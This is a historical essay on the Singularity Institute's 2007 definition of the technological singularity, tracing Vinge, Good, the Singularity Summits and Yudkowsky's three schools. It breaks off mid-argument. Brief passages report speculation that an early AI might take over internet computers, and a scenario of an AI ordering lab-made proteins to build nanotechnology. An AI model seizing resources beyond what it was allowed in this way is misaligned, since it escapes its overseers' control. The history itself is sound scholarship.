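# The Singularity Institute's 2007 definition of the technological singularity and how it has been revised

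## The word "singularity" and the Singularity Institute before 2007

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point after which technology, above all machine intelligence, will have changed human life beyond recognition. Writers have used the term for at least four things: the creation of minds smarter than human ones, a limit past which people can no longer predict the future, a general speeding-up of technological progress, and a runaway process in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines. The British mathematician I. J. Good called this last process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In 2007 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit in California, defined the singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and argued that such an intelligence would improve the technology that had produced it. The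 institute later dropped the word, and in 2013 renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### A term from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a function has a singularity at a point where it has no value or where its value grows without limit. For example, 1/x has a singularity at x = 0. It equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but it has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined. When an equation for a real quantity has a singularity, scientists usually conclude that the equation no longer describes the quantity there, because no one has ever measured an infinite quantity.

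The standard example of a singularity in physics is the centre of a black hole. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that the matter of a collapsing star reaches infinite density there. Most physicists take this to mean that the theory fails at the centre and must be replaced by a better one. Popular writing about technology often confuses the centre with the event horizon, the surface around a black hole from inside which no light escapes. One reader of *FAI FAQ draft*, an explanation of the technological singularity posted online for comment, objected that physics "works mighty fine at the event horizon" and breaks down only at or near the singularity. The objection is sound, and it matters for the analogy because a horizon hides events from people outside it but doesn't cause the theory to fail.

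The best-known early use of "singularity" for human history comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that humanity seemed, because of these changes, to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

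Later writers often credit von Neumann with the idea because of this one sentence, which is weak evidence. The words are Ulam's. He put a remark of von Neumann's in quotation marks in the sentence just before, but he used none here, and he did not record which of them brought up the comparison. The subject was technology in general, with no mention of machines that think better than people, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on the theory of automata. The meaning of "essential" is also uncertain. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function swings so wildly that it comes as close as you like to every possible value, rather than simply growing to infinity. Ulam may have meant that, or may only have meant "fundamental".

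Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later linked the word to greater-than-human intelligence, and the founders of the Singularity Institute adopted that narrower sense.

### An institute for creating the singularity

In January 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher aged twenty, proposed a nonprofit institute that would bring the singularity about. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000), which set out the proposal, explained the term as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence". The institute's 2007 definition used almost the same words.

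The plan rested on what Yudkowsky called a seed AI, a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time, until it passed human ability. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He set these deadlines because he thought that weapons built with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, might wipe out humanity, and that a superhuman AI had to be built first to prevent this.

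Yudkowsky founded the institute that July in Atlanta, Georgia, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supplied the first money. In a later account of its history, the institute calls the Atkinses internet entrepreneurs. Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky had met on a mailing list of the Extropians, a circle of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to enlarge human abilities), according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of an encyclopedia article. The exact day of the founding is uncertain, since that article gives 22 July and the more carefully dated *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 27 July.

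When Natasha Vita-More, a fellow transhumanist, asked whether the institute meant to do research on the coming singularity or to practise a belief system, Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins (2000) relayed the exchange with approval in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* and added that somebody else was already working on conferences and publicity. The following spring, Yudkowsky (2001) invited the first tax-deductible donations in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* In a fuller version of the notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI.

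That was still the stated purpose in the spring of 2004, when a blogger copied out the institute's account of itself under the title *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*. The institute called itself a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". It explained the name by comparing the limits of physics with the limits of prediction. Present-day physics breaks down at the centre of a black hole, and people's model of the future breaks down once that future contains smarter-than-human minds. Since technology is a product of intelligence, the effect also "snowballs", as smart minds create smarter ones, which create smarter ones still. The paragraph already contained three ideas, which were the arrival of smarter minds, a reason why nobody could see past that event, and a feedback loop that would follow from it. It did not separate them, even though a reader could accept that smarter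 minds are possible and doubt that they would snowball.

The institute's more formal definition was tidier. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, the first issue of a bulletin for supporters, reprinted the opening of a web page called "What is the Singularity?", which the institute had added to its site in 2002. It begins:

> The singularity is the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence.

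The paragraph then lists technologies that might lead there, starting with artificial intelligence, the one people mention most. The others are direct links between brains and computers, biological augmentation of the brain, genetic engineering, and computer emulation of a brain from very detailed scans. Some would probably arrive much earlier than others, but each was independent of the rest, and any of them could produce smarter-than-human intelligence if it became sophisticated enough.

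This wording gives the singularity no date or speed, and allows it to happen without AI, for instance through an enhanced human being. The opening sentence makes no claim about prediction. *What is the Singularity?* (2010), a blogger's repost from November of that year, still has the same paragraph with little changed except a capital S.

### From building AI to making it safe

The institute's 2000 plan treated AI as the safe technology, but the institute gave up that view in stages. In June 2001 it published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work by Yudkowsky on how to build an AI whose goals would be reliably good for people. The institute now admitted that an AI might turn out badly, but it still planned to build one as fast as money allowed.

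Yudkowsky dates the real change to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and seeing that what they "really would have done", so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, was kill people, himself included. He had argued that the risk of going ahead without full knowledge was worth taking, but had never quite believed that the bad outcome could happen. He decided that the proper response was to stop and say that he did not yet know how to write the program, even though this lowered his standing among researchers who respected only people with code or a plan to start coding.

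He gave this account of his conversion six years later, and the bulletin of May 2004 makes the change look less abrupt. The institute still aimed to produce "the world's first artificial general intelligence", meaning an AI able to turn to any intellectual task as people can. Emerson reported that the design was close to completion and that the institute had begun recruiting programmers, with two team members confirmed so far. The change was that the institute would not start a project that might endanger humanity until it had proof that the result would be good for everyone, and the theory of friendliness needed for such a proof was unfinished. The same bulletin advised accelerating AI in order to accelerate the singularity, and making sure that the AI is friendly in order to protect the singularity.

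The institute updated its public descriptions of itself over the next three years. By April 2006 its main goal was "to ensure the creation of beneficial AI", and it listed global catastrophic risks among its fields of research. In May 2007, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it adopted a new mission of developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence. It still intended to build such a system, but although it had once existed solely to create the singularity, it now mostly explained why somebody had to make the singularity go well.

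### The Singularity Summits

Very few people did all this work. The largest gift in the bulletin's list of donors for March and April 2004 was $7,000, several supporters gave ten dollars a month, and the institute was trying to raise $20,000 for what it called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. Most of its donors were transhumanists and futurists. In February 2005 it moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of them lived. The next winter, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, matched up to $100,000 of other people's donations and joined the institute's board of advisers.

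The first Singularity Summit took place on 13 May 2006 in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium. Entry was free, and an online listing by michaelroyames, *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), put the seating at around 1,800. MIRI's page on the series, *Singularity Summit*, names the institute, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as founders. At the time, though, the institute's director, Tyler Emerson, wrote to the blog Fight Aging!, which had published *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, to correct the impression that the event was the institute's own. He pointed out that Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program had organised the day and that the institute was one of several co-sponsors, though a small organisation had good reason to want the university's name ahead of its own.

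Kurzweil was the main attraction. He had sat on the institute's advisory board since 2004, his book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out in 2005, and his website was another of the co-sponsors. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blogger's account of the day, calls him "perhaps the most visible exponent" of the idea. He went on to speak at every summit up to the last one that the institute ran, in 2012. However, he and the organisers defined the singularity differently. In the press release that Yudkowsky sent to a mailing list (*Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, 2006), the organisers describe it as a hypothesised creation of superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human minds. In the next paragraph, Kurzweil describes it as a future period of technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. The online listing gives a third definition, a point in technological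 development beyond which present models of the future stop giving reliable answers. In his own talk, Yudkowsky avoided the word and discussed "the human importance of the intelligence explosion".

The speakers at the first summit, not all of them believers, included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the novelist Cory Doctorow and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who appeared by video link from Maine. The second summit, on 8 and 9 September 2007, brought in more people who built machines for a living, among them the AI researcher Peter Norvig and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who gave a talk called "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". Thiel spoke about financial markets. MIRI says the summits usually drew more than 800 scientists, entrepreneurs and academics. By 2007 the institute was addressing investors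 and some well-known researchers as well as the mailing lists where it had begun, and its audience had grown much faster than its research staff.

The summits continued every year, in the San Francisco area and later in New York too, and the programme spread well beyond AI. At the 2012 meeting, Steven Pinker spoke about the history of violence and Carl Zimmer about viruses. The institute's staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the event brought in slightly more money than it cost. In 2012 the institute sold the summit to Singularity University, a teaching venture Kurzweil had helped to found.

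### What AI could do in 2007

Little in AI at the time resembled a mind that might surpass its makers. Programs did very well at narrow tasks with clear rules. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and in the summer of 2007 researchers announced that a computer had solved draughts, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. At full-sized Go, which has far more possible positions, good amateurs still beat the best programs. A Stanford team under Sebastian Thrun, who spoke at the first summit, had a major success in 2005, when its car won the $2 million DARPA Grand Challenge by driving itself 132 miles across the Mojave Desert on a course with almost no other traffic.

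No program could hold an open-ended conversation, reliably say what was in an ordinary photograph, or write useful software from a description in plain English. There had been even less progress on self-improving programs. When Yudkowsky looked for an existing seed AI in 2000, the best he could find was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat had written around 1980. It had come up with new ideas in game-playing and circuit design, but its source code was not available. Forecasts at the summits were still bold. Kurzweil expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Ben Goertzel, who became the institute's director of research in September 2007, called his talk that month "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try".

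## What the institute said the singularity was in 2007

In 2007, the Singularity Institute's website explained the singularity with a text that was already five years old. In *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced on 1 October 2002 that a page called "What is the Singularity?" had just replaced an older introduction. He probably wrote the page himself, since it refers readers to "our" paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which is his 2002 paper. The page also gives the speed of current computer chips as about 2 GHz, which fits 2002 better than 2007.

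The institute kept the wording for a long time. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was still quoting the first sentence from the institute's site seven years later, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). In a note on his personal website, apparently written in 2006, Yudkowsky had called everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". Taken literally, that includes the institute's explanation of its own name. But the institute left the page up, and he went on using the page's main argument.

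### The definition and what follows from it

The first sentence of the institute's 2007 text defines the singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Most of the rest describes what would happen next. The institute's two main claims were that people could not predict a world with such minds in it, and that the new intelligence would feed back into the technology that had produced it.

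The institute introduced the claim about prediction by crediting Vinge with a comparison to black holes, where models of physics break down. It gave no reference, but the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes Vinge making the comparison in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft* later complained that Vinge's well-known 1993 article does not mention black holes, and that Wikipedia's source for the comparison was the institute's own page.

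The institute went on to argue that people in the fifteenth century could not have predicted the twentieth, although human brains did not change in between. It concluded that forecasts should fail much worse when the brains themselves improve. The last such improvement was the rise of modern humans about a hundred thousand years ago, and the institute asked whether a gathering of apes could have foreseen it, or understood it if somebody had explained it to them.

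The institute made a separate argument for the feedback loop. Human intelligence produces all technology, so if some technology can raise intelligence, the improved minds will be better at producing technology, including the kind that raises intelligence, and this "closes the loop". The clearest example is an AI improving its own source code. The institute also gave two slower examples involving humans: people with brain-computer interfaces who design the next generation of interfaces, and biologically enhanced people who work on an AI project. In the last example, the loop passes from one technology to another, so it could continue even if biological enhancement had reached its limit. The institute did not estimate how large each gain would be.

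It was explicit, however, about which of these ideas mattered most. The key moment was the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, because that alone would make the future unlike the past. It did not take a steep curve of self-improvement:

> One mind significantly beyond the humanly possible level would represent a Singularity.

The institute expected more than one improvement, but wrote that this did not make the first one matter any less.

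The institute defined the singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence through technology. People often summarise its view as a point at which technology enhances intelligence in a feedback loop, which treats a consequence as part of the definition. The difference affects what counts as evidence. If engineers built a mind smarter than any human and it then failed for fifty years to build a better one, the singularity would have occurred in the institute's sense, but anyone who had predicted a feedback loop would have been wrong.

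Readers' confusion was somewhat understandable. Near the end of the page, the institute compared "the dynamic of the Singularity" to a row of dominoes, an avalanche that starts with a pebble, and an upright object tipping over, all images of a process that runs away once triggered. Earlier, it said that its "basic definition" made the point that extrapolation breaks down, but the definition does not include that point. Yudkowsky had once treated the definition and the breakdown as a single idea. In a March 2000 letter in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, he told readers that the word "really means" the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of prediction. He was objecting to a contributor who had used it for the rapid pace of change.

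By 2007 Yudkowsky was emphasizing the feedback loop most. In a five-minute introduction he wrote for a small conference that year, he repeated the interface example, in which each generation of users designs a better device for the next, and credited the idea to I. J. Good. He also made a bolder claim than the web page had: "if you can improve intelligence even a little, the process accelerates". He compared this to a pen balanced on one end, which falls the rest of the way once it tilts. The comparison illustrates how a small push could have a large effect, but a pen falls because of gravity, and the only comparable force he named was the loop itself.

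He then gave an example of what the loop might do to the world. A very fast AI works out how proteins fold, emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build machines that build smaller machines, until a few days later it has molecular nanotechnology. He said that whether it then feeds the hungry or wipes out humanity depends on how its makers designed it. He also said that "AI" covers every possible mind that does not work like a human one, so nobody can say in general what an AI would do. Throughout the talk he called the process an intelligence explosion.

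### Faster minds and smarter minds

The institute discussed three ways a mind could surpass human ones: thinking faster, thinking better, or being able to improve itself. It gave the most figures for speed, which is the easiest to measure. Signals travel along the fastest human nerve fibres at about 150 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million, two million times faster. Most neurons can fire no more than 200 times a second, while a 2 GHz chip goes through two billion cycles, ten million times as many. The institute concluded that speeding up thought by a factor of a million should at least be physically possible.

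A year lasts about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than normal would live through a year in 31.6 seconds, which the institute gave as 31. About 2,470 years passed between the birth of Socrates and 2002. The fast mind would experience that much time in roughly 21.7 hours, so the institute's figure of "under twenty-two hours" is correct.

These ratios compare single parts, but a brain gets its power from a huge number of slow parts working at once. The page gives the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, as about a hundred trillion. If every synapse were active 200 times a second, there would be twenty quadrillion events a second. If a 2 GHz chip could handle one event per cycle, it would take ten million chips to run one brain at its ordinary speed, and ten trillion to run it a million times faster. This is a crude upper estimate, since most synapses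 are quiet most of the time, but it shows how far "physically possible" was from anything a laboratory could have built.

The institute expected exponential progress in hardware to close the gap. It wrote that chip speeds were "still increasing exponentially", which was true in 2002 but no longer true by 2007. Clock speeds levelled off at between 3 and 4 GHz around 2005, and manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip instead. The institute also suggested that the first AI might close the gap sooner by buying, renting or taking over a large share of the computers on the internet, which would give it hundreds or thousands of times the computing power its makers had used.

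Still, the institute thought speed "comparatively unimportant next to creating better intelligence", and supported this by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, with prefrontal areas about six times as large, and the page gives the two species' DNA as 98.4% similar. That leaves a difference of 1.6% of three billion base pairs, or 48 million. Each base pair can take four forms and so carries two bits, which makes the difference 96 million bits, or 12 million bytes. The institute inferred that at most this much extra "software" turns a chimpanzee into a human.

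"At most" was too strong, because the figure leaves out DNA that one species has and the other lacks. When researchers published the chimpanzee genome in 2005, the total difference came to about 4%, or thirty million bytes by the same method. That is still very little, and the institute was right on its main point, that human intelligence did not require thousandfold gains in brain size or speed. This doesn't show that engineers could find another such change. Evolution took millions of years to produce the last one, and the institute's only argument about the difficulty was that human evolution seemed to have sped up over time.

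Self-improvement depends on both of the other abilities. A smarter mind would find it easier to design faster hardware or improve itself. A mind that could read and rewrite its own source code would already have a kind of smartness that humans lack, and might use it to run faster. The institute thought rewriting a mind was much harder than making ordinary code run faster.

### Four test cases

The definition requires only that somebody create a smarter-than-human mind. If a surgeon enhanced one person until she was clearly more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, that would be a singularity by the institute's definition, even if she had no interest in enhancing anybody else. On the technology site Slashdot, *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit* (runamock, 2007) introduced the idea with Good's account of machines that design better machines. A reader replied that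 an enhanced human would probably have other priorities, and expected such a person to manipulate the stock market, build weapons or pursue political power. Those actions might change history, but they wouldn't start a feedback loop.

The institute's definition excludes an ordinary engineer whose brain has been copied into a computer and run a million times faster, because speeding up a whole mind "doesn't make it smarter". The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, an essay in a series on whether and how the singularity will happen, illustrates the distinction with a pack of dogs, who would not discover the theory of relativity however long they tried. The comparison is weaker for humans, who did discover relativity. The copied engineer would get through a forty-year career in 21 minutes, and a team of copies could do a thousand years of thinking in less than nine hours. If people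 can build a smarter-than-human mind, and the work is mostly thinking, these copies might build one the day they were switched on. An observer outside the computer might then see little difference between this case and the ones the definition includes.

A brain-computer interface with modest gains is harder to classify. If it raised a person of average ability to the level of a good physicist, nobody would have exceeded the human range, so there would be no singularity. If it made the best physicist slightly better, the result would fit the first sentence of the definition, because she would be smarter than any human before her, but it would fail the later requirement that the mind be "significantly" beyond the human level. The institute did not say how much is significant, and no accepted scale of intelligence extends past the best humans. Under Yudkowsky's 2007 account of the loop, even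 a small gain would be enough to start it.

In the last case, the loop's gains shrink toward zero. An anonymous Slashdot reader described this case in reply to runamock, asking what happens if the intelligence of the best machine you can design grows more slowly than your own intelligence. To use invented numbers, suppose the best human designer has an intelligence of 100 and can build a mind of 120. That mind builds one of 130, which builds one of 135, and so on, with each gain half as large as the one before. The loop never stops, but the gains add up to only 40, so no mind gets past 140. Under the institute's definition, the singularity took place when the first mind well beyond the human level appeared, perhaps at 120, but Good's explosion, which was supposed to leave human intelligence "far behind", might never happen.

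Another reader told the objector to stop using "actual logic and maths", because this was "the Nerd Rapture" and the faithful would not tolerate heresy. The objection deserved a better answer, because it shows that improvements can feed into one another without causing runaway growth. The outcome depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

### Three schools of thought

Yudkowsky had tried to sort out the different meanings the day before that exchange. On 8 September 2007, the first day of the second Singularity Summit, he gave a talk that divided singularity thinking into three schools. A written version appeared on the Singularity Institute's blog on 30 September under the title *Three Major Singularity Schools*. In it, Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a core claim and a bolder "strong claim":

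| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect as much change as they saw in the past will expect too little. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive, AI included. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
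| Event horizon | Humans have been the smartest minds on Earth for a hundred thousand years. Technology will soon improve on them, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than any human would improve the technology that made them, which creates a positive feedback cycle. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. | I. J. Good and Yudkowsky himself |

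The fizzling loop fits the core claim of the intelligence explosion school but not the strong one, because each gain leads to another only half as large. Yudkowsky compared the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split.

He held that the three core claims support one another. He did not explain how, but the connections are fairly clear. If technology is accelerating, the means of improving intelligence should arrive sooner than people expect. Smarter minds would be a reason to expect a future stranger than the past. A feedback loop would produce more of those minds and greatly accelerate technological progress. Still, a person can accept one claim without accepting the others. For example, someone who thinks technological progress has slowed down can still believe in an intelligence explosion.

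The strong claims conflict with one another. Yudkowsky's example was a forecaster who takes Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the world in 2099. Doubling every two years from 2007 to 2099 would mean 46 doublings, which would multiply the number of transistors by about seventy trillion. The forecaster contradicts the event horizon school because he claims to know something about a world run by minds he cannot predict.

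He has also contradicted the intelligence explosion school, which expects progress to speed up enormously when the minds doing the research run on transistors. If each doubling took two years of thought and, unrealistically, no time for experiments or building factories, researchers running a million times faster would finish each doubling in 63 seconds and all 46 in about 48 minutes. Real factories would slow them down a great deal. But the forecaster's date of 2099 assumes that researchers stay as slow as people are, which would no longer be true in an intelligence explosion.

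Yudkowsky said that all three strong claims tend to contradict each other, but his example leaves out the mildest conflict, between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. If the future after smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can justifiably predict that those minds will rapidly become superintelligent. A defender of both claims could drop the word "absolutely" and say that people can foresee how capable such minds will become, but not what they will do.

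The institute's definition is separate from the three schools. The event horizon and intelligence explosion schools both assume that somebody will create smarter-than-human minds, but disagree about what matters most afterwards. Sandberg, who collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature, made the same distinction. He put the institute's definition under "emergence of superintelligence" and Good and Yudkowsky under "intelligence explosion". The label "emergence of superintelligence" is slightly inaccurate, because the institute required only a mind significantly beyond the human level, and superintelligence usually means one far beyond it.

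Yudkowsky complained that people kept mashing the three schools into "Singularity paste". He also rejected most of the many other definitions he had come across, because they lacked separate premises and conclusions. His example was an old list of frequently asked questions by the Extropians, a transhumanist group, which defined the singularity as an inflection point, when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what would follow from it.

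His demand for an argument was reasonable, and Sandberg supplied one. He supposed that the universe contains only a limited amount of useful knowledge, and that discoveries get harder as less remains to be found. Knowledge then follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest when people have learned half of what there is to know. In this model, the singularity is a brief passage between a world with almost no technology and one with nearly all the technology it can ever have. This argument has premises and a conclusion, whether or not the premises are true. By Yudkowsky's standard, the opening sentence of the institute's page also needs the arguments about prediction and feedback that follow it to count as a thesis.

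He was more annoyed by a "dreaded fourth meaning", which he called apocalyptism and parodied in the voice of someone who has read a blog post about a newspaper article. This person has heard that a bunch of "crazy nerds" expect "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing" to happen, and concludes that it must be a religion for geeks. The parody contains no claim about intelligence, prediction or speed, because his point was that people who dismissed the singularity this way had not said which idea they were dismissing.

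### What the newspapers reported

Newspapers published many articles that month. Omohundro (2007), a speaker at the summit and an adviser to the institute, estimated in *The Singularity Summit 2007* that about 1,000 people attended, including representatives of more than 40 media outlets. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, estimated the audience at about 600.

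The institute had not told reporters what the singularity was, so they had to find their own definition. Its press release of 13 August, which Emerson (2007) sent to a mailing list as *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, used the word "Singularity" many times without defining it. In the release, the institute promised that seventeen thinkers would debate the dangers of advanced AI and how far off self-improving AI might be.

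On the eve of the event, Abate (2007), in the *San Francisco Chronicle* article *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, explained the singularity as the day when machines become smart, and perhaps ambitious, enough to reprogram themselves. This defines the singularity by self-improvement alone. It leaves out the enhanced humans whom the institute had deliberately included, and it would count a program that rewrote its own code without ever becoming as intelligent as a person.

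The Associated Press's *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007) began with a black hole, where the laws of physics "no longer make sense", and then described a point at which machines become smarter than their makers. Many more people probably saw this version, since news sites republished it. Fox News ran it as *Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans*. The reporter came fairly close to the institute's definition and seems to have read its web page or talked to its staff, because the story repeats the threefold growth of the human brain and the million-fold speedup. The story, which appeared three weeks before Yudkowsky published his complaint about apocalyptism, also mentions critics who had called the whole thing the "nerdocalypse".

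The AP story gave 2029 as Kurzweil's date for the singularity, but that was his date for human-level AI. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he had put the singularity, by which he meant a period of extremely rapid change, in 2045. The mistake is easy to make for anyone using the institute's definition, under which AI that had just passed the human level would be a singularity or very nearly one.

Bailey, writing in *Reason* magazine two days after the summit, was the most careful of the reporters. He named all three schools, explained each in a few sentences, and quoted Yudkowsky's remark that they "don't imply each other or require each other". He also repeated the figure of 31 seconds for a year of thinking.

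Even so, not everyone in the hall absorbed the distinctions. Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, described the first school as "the idea of futurism being 'linear'", when Yudkowsky's point was that people wrongly expect change to be linear. She thought most of the other speakers who worked on AI used "singularity" to mean the point or period at which someone develops an AI that surpasses human intelligence in some obvious, important way. This is close to the institute's definition without the routes that enhance human intelligence. Several speakers also compared powerful AI to a black hole, beyond which nobody could predict what would happen.

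### The organisers' definition in 2009

Two years later the summit's organisers were using a different definition from the one on the institute's website. *Singing the Singularity* (Treder, 2009) quoted the organisers' definition in July 2009, ahead of the fourth summit in New York. They described the singularity as "an 'event horizon' in the predictability of human technological development", past which present models of the future may stop giving reliable answers. They said it would follow the creation of strong AI or the enhancement of human intelligence. An online listing for the first summit, in 2006, had already used much the same phrase about models of the future.

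This reverses the 2002 page, which defined the singularity as the creation of smarter minds and treated the failure of prediction as one of its effects. The organisers instead define the singularity as the failure of prediction and treat smarter minds as its cause. The engineer running a million times faster would now qualify if his work made the future hard enough to foresee, while a smarter mind that spent its life writing poetry might not. The threshold is also lower, because futurists often use "strong AI" for a machine that matches human intelligence in general without exceeding it.

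In the same month, the institute's press release for the event, *The Singularity Summit* (2009), described the conference differently again, as devoted to "increasing intelligence and accelerating change", and quoted Kurzweil calling it the premier conference on the singularity. Between them, the institute's publicity and website therefore included all three of Yudkowsky's schools, with no indication to newcomers that they were different. When *Reason* announced the New York meeting that autumn, it defined the singularity by speed, as a future time when change is "so fast we cannot even imagine what will happen" (Reason's *Risk, Responsibility, Robots*). It did not mention smarter-than-human intelligence.

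## The singularity as a limit on prediction

In 2009, the summit organisers defined the singularity as an "event horizon" for prediction, drawing on Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983, he published a column in the magazine *Omni* that he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" on his website's page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

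Vinge wrote in *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and people would not understand the world beyond it. He thought this was already a problem for science-fiction writers, because a realistic story about travel between the stars must be set in a distant future, which would contain minds that no author could portray. To set a story more than a century ahead, a writer had to put a nuclear war in between so that the world would still make sense to readers.

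### The 1993 paper

Vinge set out the full argument ten years later, at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or a large computer network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman themselves. Biologists might also improve the human intellect. The institute's list of technologies nine years later was similar, but it left out networks and added brain emulation.

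All of these routes except biology depended largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He still thought the range reasonable in his 2003 notes, which are included in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013), a reprint of the paper. Vinge (2010) told a conference of AI researchers that he was keeping to the same range, which ends four years from now.

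Vinge wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," and expected that without it people would accumulate technical riches and never properly absorb them. He also used this point to distinguish his view from the one in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. In the 2001 interview, he agreed with von Neumann that the situation would become unknowable, but von Neumann had attributed this to very advanced technology, while Vinge thought the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than humans.

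If the future is hard to follow only because it arrives too quickly, more time or a faster brain would help. Vinge doubted that these would be enough. Like the institute later, he distinguished faster thinking, which he called "weak superhumanity", from better thinking, or "strong superhumanity", and he believed that considering the strong kind would give the best guesses about the future.

In Vinge's 1993 paper, the singularity is the creation of superhuman minds, and the failure of prediction is a consequence of it. Vinge called the event a singularity because it was a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he reported that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". The institute's 2002 web page put the two ideas in the same order, so it was closer to Vinge than the organisers' 2009 definition was.

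### Black holes and horizons

The comparison with a black hole comes from the 1983 *Omni* column. *FAI FAQ draft* quoted the phrase "event horizon" as coming from the 1993 paper, but one of the draft's readers could not find the comparison there. That reader was right. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), the version of the paper in *Whole Earth Review*, mentions neither a black hole nor an event horizon, although it lists the column among its sources. Yudkowsky made the phrase the name of a school of thought in 2007, but people on the Extropians' mailing list were already writing about the singularity's event horizon in 1998.

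Vinge had compared the future with the centre of a black hole, where the theory does fail, and he did not much like the word "horizon". In a September 1998 message to the same list, he granted that it would suit somebody who was becoming more than human, since that person's view would keep moving forward. For everyone else, he thought it sounded too much like earlier technological horizons, which people had adapted to, whereas he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also thought "horizon" implied that the same person travels on. As a counterexample, he gave a fertilised egg that becomes a child, which could be called an enhanced egg, although so much has changed that the description seems wrong.

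Vinge (2005) later explained his preferred word, "singularity", more fully in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. In mathematics, he said, a singularity is a place where something stops being regular, though nothing has to become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly, and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". "Less knowable" is a much weaker claim than "unknowable", and Vinge alternated between the two for years.

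### Predicting a smarter mind

Vinge supported his claim about prediction mainly with analogies, above all with the rise of humans among the animals. Yudkowsky turned it into an argument in his 2007 account of the event horizon school, and used IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as his example. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. To know what a mind will do, you have to be at least as smart as that mind.
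2. Technology will create minds smarter than any human.
3. Those minds will determine what happens from then on.
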